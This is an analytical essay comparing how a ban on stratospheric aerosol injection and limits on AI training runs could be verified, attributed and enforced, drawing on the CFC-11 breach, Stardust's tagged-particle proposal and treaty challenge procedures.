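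Detection has failed to bring compliance in another case. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its parties to destroy, as far as possible, HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* puts global emissions at 14,000 tonnes in 2023. That was lower than in 2019, but still five times what governments had reported for 2021.

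### How far the case carries over

An SAI programme should be easier to notice than the CFC-11 breach. In years without large eruptions, the stratosphere holds 0.1 to 0.2 Tg of sulphur as aerosol. A programme of 1 Tg S a year would eventually add about 1 Tg, or five to ten times the background, compared with 0.2% for the CFC-11 breach. The ban would also cover the release itself, so there would be no equivalent of the foam that hid most of the CFC-11 and keeps leaking it for decades.

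The arguments over the evidence would be similar to those in the CFC-11 case, though. Montzka's team had to separate new emissions from changes in the winds, and an SAI verifier would have to separate injected sulphur from volcanic sulphur. Reflective plans modelling that may help with this. The problem would be harder if injection started slowly, and the CFC-11 case suggests that a small, ambiguous signal can take years to lead to a published accusation.

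Politics also helped in the CFC-11 case. The gas was cheap and made good foam, so companies had a commercial motive to use it. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered its production, and the government could crack down on the companies without giving up anything it valued. If the same government were running an SAI fleet or a secret training run, it would have to investigate itself.

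Montzka's team compared declared CFC-11 production with the monitoring network's measurements of the air, but nobody can check the world's declared AI training against a physical total in this way. The nearest equivalent is a count of chips, which gives only an upper limit on the amount of training. One similarity is that closing the factory didn't recover the illegal foam it had already made, just as shutting down a developer wouldn't recover copies of its model.

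### Whose sulphur is it?

Nothing in a sulphate layer identifies who made it, but for the first few days an analyst can trace it back to its source, as with the CFC-11 plumes. Winds in the lower stratosphere blow at about 10 metres a second, or roughly 860 kilometres a day, so a three-day-old plume is probably within about 2,600 kilometres of its source. After six or seven weeks, the same wind has carried it around the Earth at the Equator, and other injected sulphur has mixed into it. Early detection therefore helps a verifier identify the culprit as well as respond in time. A verifier who relied on the droplets and noticed the layer after six months would know that something was wrong, but would have to find the culprit by other means, such as records of flights and sulphur shipments.

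Tracing a plume might still lead to the wrong party, because an operator could fly from a rented airport in another country or hire a private company. The use of aircraft does make the responsible party easier to identify, since a fleet needs crews, fuel and a runway, and someone has to pay for them.

The best excuse for an operator breaking the ban would be a volcanic eruption. If there had been a real eruption, the excuse would work for a single season, until the volcanic sulphur declined and the operator's sulphur remained.

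### The tagged particles that Stardust proposes

Stardust's staff and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, proposed another answer in May 2026. In *From Particles to Policy*, they suggested that states carrying out SAI together should use manufactured solid particles, each carrying a code that shows where it was made.

The code would have two parts. The first would be a combination of harmless trace elements or unusual isotope ratios, unique to each batch, which the manufacturer would add. Anyone who sampled the stratosphere could compare this combination with public production records. The second would be a chemical fingerprint of the factory, from its materials and equipment or from markers added on purpose. Only a central authority and approved laboratories would know the fingerprint. If a cheat copied a public code onto particles from another factory, the particles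 would still have the wrong fingerprint.

The number of possible codes is not the difficulty. If there are $N$ batches and each code holds $b$ bits of information, the chance that any two batches share a code is about

$$P \approx \frac{N(N-1)}{2^{b+1}}$$

If a hundred million batches each had a random 53-bit code, there would be a roughly even chance that at least two shared the same code. Twenty trace markers, each at one of ten concentrations, give $10^{20}$ combinations, or about 66 bits, which cuts that chance to one in 20,000.

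Reading the codes looks harder. In a layer of 5 million tonnes, a ten-tonne batch accounts for one particle in 500,000, and a sample will contain particles from a great many batches. Measuring them all together would give an average of thousands of codes, so a laboratory would have to read particles one at a time. A silica sphere half a micrometre across weighs about a seventh of a trillionth of a gram, and the trace elements are a tiny fraction of that. Yahav and colleagues leave testing of their tracing methods to future trials, which would start with minuscule amounts and later extend to two or three cooperating states.

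The system would also be much less useful for a ban than for a joint programme. In a joint programme, tags could show which member had flown too much or too little. Under a complete ban, nobody would have an authorised tag, and a cheat would have no reason to use one. Yahav and colleagues count untagged particles as evidence of a rogue programme, and an engineered silica sphere would at least rule out a volcano. But the cheat could use SO2, whose droplets form in the air and can't carry a factory code in this way, so they would be untagged like the sulphate from an eruption. Yahav and colleagues also accept that for small covert releases the signal would narrow the list of suspects without identifying the culprit. Tags would be more useful if a treaty allowed declared experiments, because verifiers could then check whether a suspicious plume came from one of them.

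Stardust has a financial interest in this idea. The paper discloses that Waxman advises the company on international law and ethics, and that the other three authors work for its laboratory. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million since 2023 and is seeking patents on its particles. A 2023 investor presentation projected full global deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though the company says this no longer reflects its thinking. The company had required outside scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. The six papers it released in May had not been peer reviewed.

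If governments accepted only traceable particles, they would exclude sulphur, a bulk commodity that nobody can patent, and favour products like Stardust's. Yahav and colleagues estimate that the particles might cost $5 a kilogram, or $25 billion a year for 5 million tonnes, but they say that deploying SAI now would be premature. One critic, Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness in solar geoengineering, told Hiar that companies can't write their own safety standards and then certify that they meet them.

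### Whose training run is it?

A computing site is easier to trace to the party responsible. It has a landowner and contracts for power and construction, and it stands in a country whose government would be answerable under a treaty. Even if shell companies hide the owner for a while, the country is still known.

The site's owner may still not be the one who broke the rule. Cloud companies rent chips to customers around the world, so a company in one country could carry out a forbidden run in a second country for the government of a third. Daley treats splitting a run across several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, because each part might look legal to its host government. He says even a treaty between the United States and China would need cooperation from other states that host chips.

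Investigators might find evidence of a banned model before they find where it was trained, for example after a cyberattack that no known system could have carried out. As with a well-mixed sulphate layer, they would have evidence of a breach but not of who was responsible. The weights don't record where they were trained, and the attacker might have stolen them. Inspectors could look for the data centre, but its chips would long since have been switched to other work.

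### Reasons to keep a breach secret

A government can cool its climate without secrecy, and it might prefer to announce the programme, take credit for saving lives in a heatwave and ask its neighbours to share the cost. *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025) calls SAI a "free-driver" problem. One actor can get an immediate benefit at low cost while most of the harm falls on others, so the danger is that somebody goes ahead openly because nobody can stop them.

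Such a government would have some reasons to hide the programme's first years. Other countries might blame it for droughts or attack its airfields. It might also hope to expand the programme before anyone objected, because opponents would then have to weigh the sudden warming that stopping it would cause. But a larger programme is easier to detect. Companies may have secrets too, as Stardust's nondisclosure agreements show, though theirs concern the product rather than its release.

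The value of an AI model often depends much more on secrecy than the value of solar geoengineering does. A government that has trained a model for hacking or intelligence loses part of its advantage when rivals find out, because they can change their defences, try to steal the model or start their own training run. A company that wants to sell its model, however, has to reveal it eventually. A country that closed its airspace and bought a million tonnes of sulphur would attract a lot of suspicion, but a laboratory that refuses to discuss its next model attracts none, because secrecy is normal in the AI industry.

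### What others could do about it

A government could first respond to SAI with protests and sanctions, since it would have months or years before the climate changed much. Martin and Moore worry about what happens if these fail, because they expect states to see a unilateral programme as a threat to national security, and some to consider military force. They doubt that international law, which allows force mainly in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council, would restrain these states. They call this a significant risk rather than an inevitable outcome.

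Force would make most sense early, when the fleet was small and the Earth had cooled very little. Attacking a programme that was offsetting a full degree of warming would bring that warming back for the attacker's own population too. A few operators would be nearly immune at any stage, since nobody has the power to stop the United States or China. Erin Sikorsky, a former US intelligence official, told Hiar that those two countries could stop somebody else's programme if they wanted to.

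Martin and Moore would prefer a treaty negotiated under the UN climate convention or the Montreal Protocol. The Montreal Protocol has a practical advantage because its scientific panel has already detected a breach from the air. The panel also covers SAI in its regular assessments, including the one due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's announcement of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

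With AI training there may be no time for a sequence of protests, so the parties would have to agree on the response in advance. Daley suggests a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site, followed by penalties that increase in steps, such as tighter inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market. The parties could also agree that a challenged site stops computing until inspectors have looked at it. This would idle few chips if the inspectors were quick. With 500 honest sites of similar size and one false alarm every other day, one-day stops would idle about a thousandth of the chips. Month-long stops would idle about 3%, including some chips that serve customers or run hospital software.

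A stop of that kind works only at sites the verifiers know about. If they discover a secret site after its run has finished, other governments can only act against the government that ran it, by seizing or destroying the chips, cutting off supplies, or abandoning the limit and training a comparable model themselves. Abandoning the limit would end the agreement, and a government that had lost confidence in its rival might do it even on poor evidence. A false accusation about SAI would be less dangerous, because the accuser could wait a few months and measure the air again.
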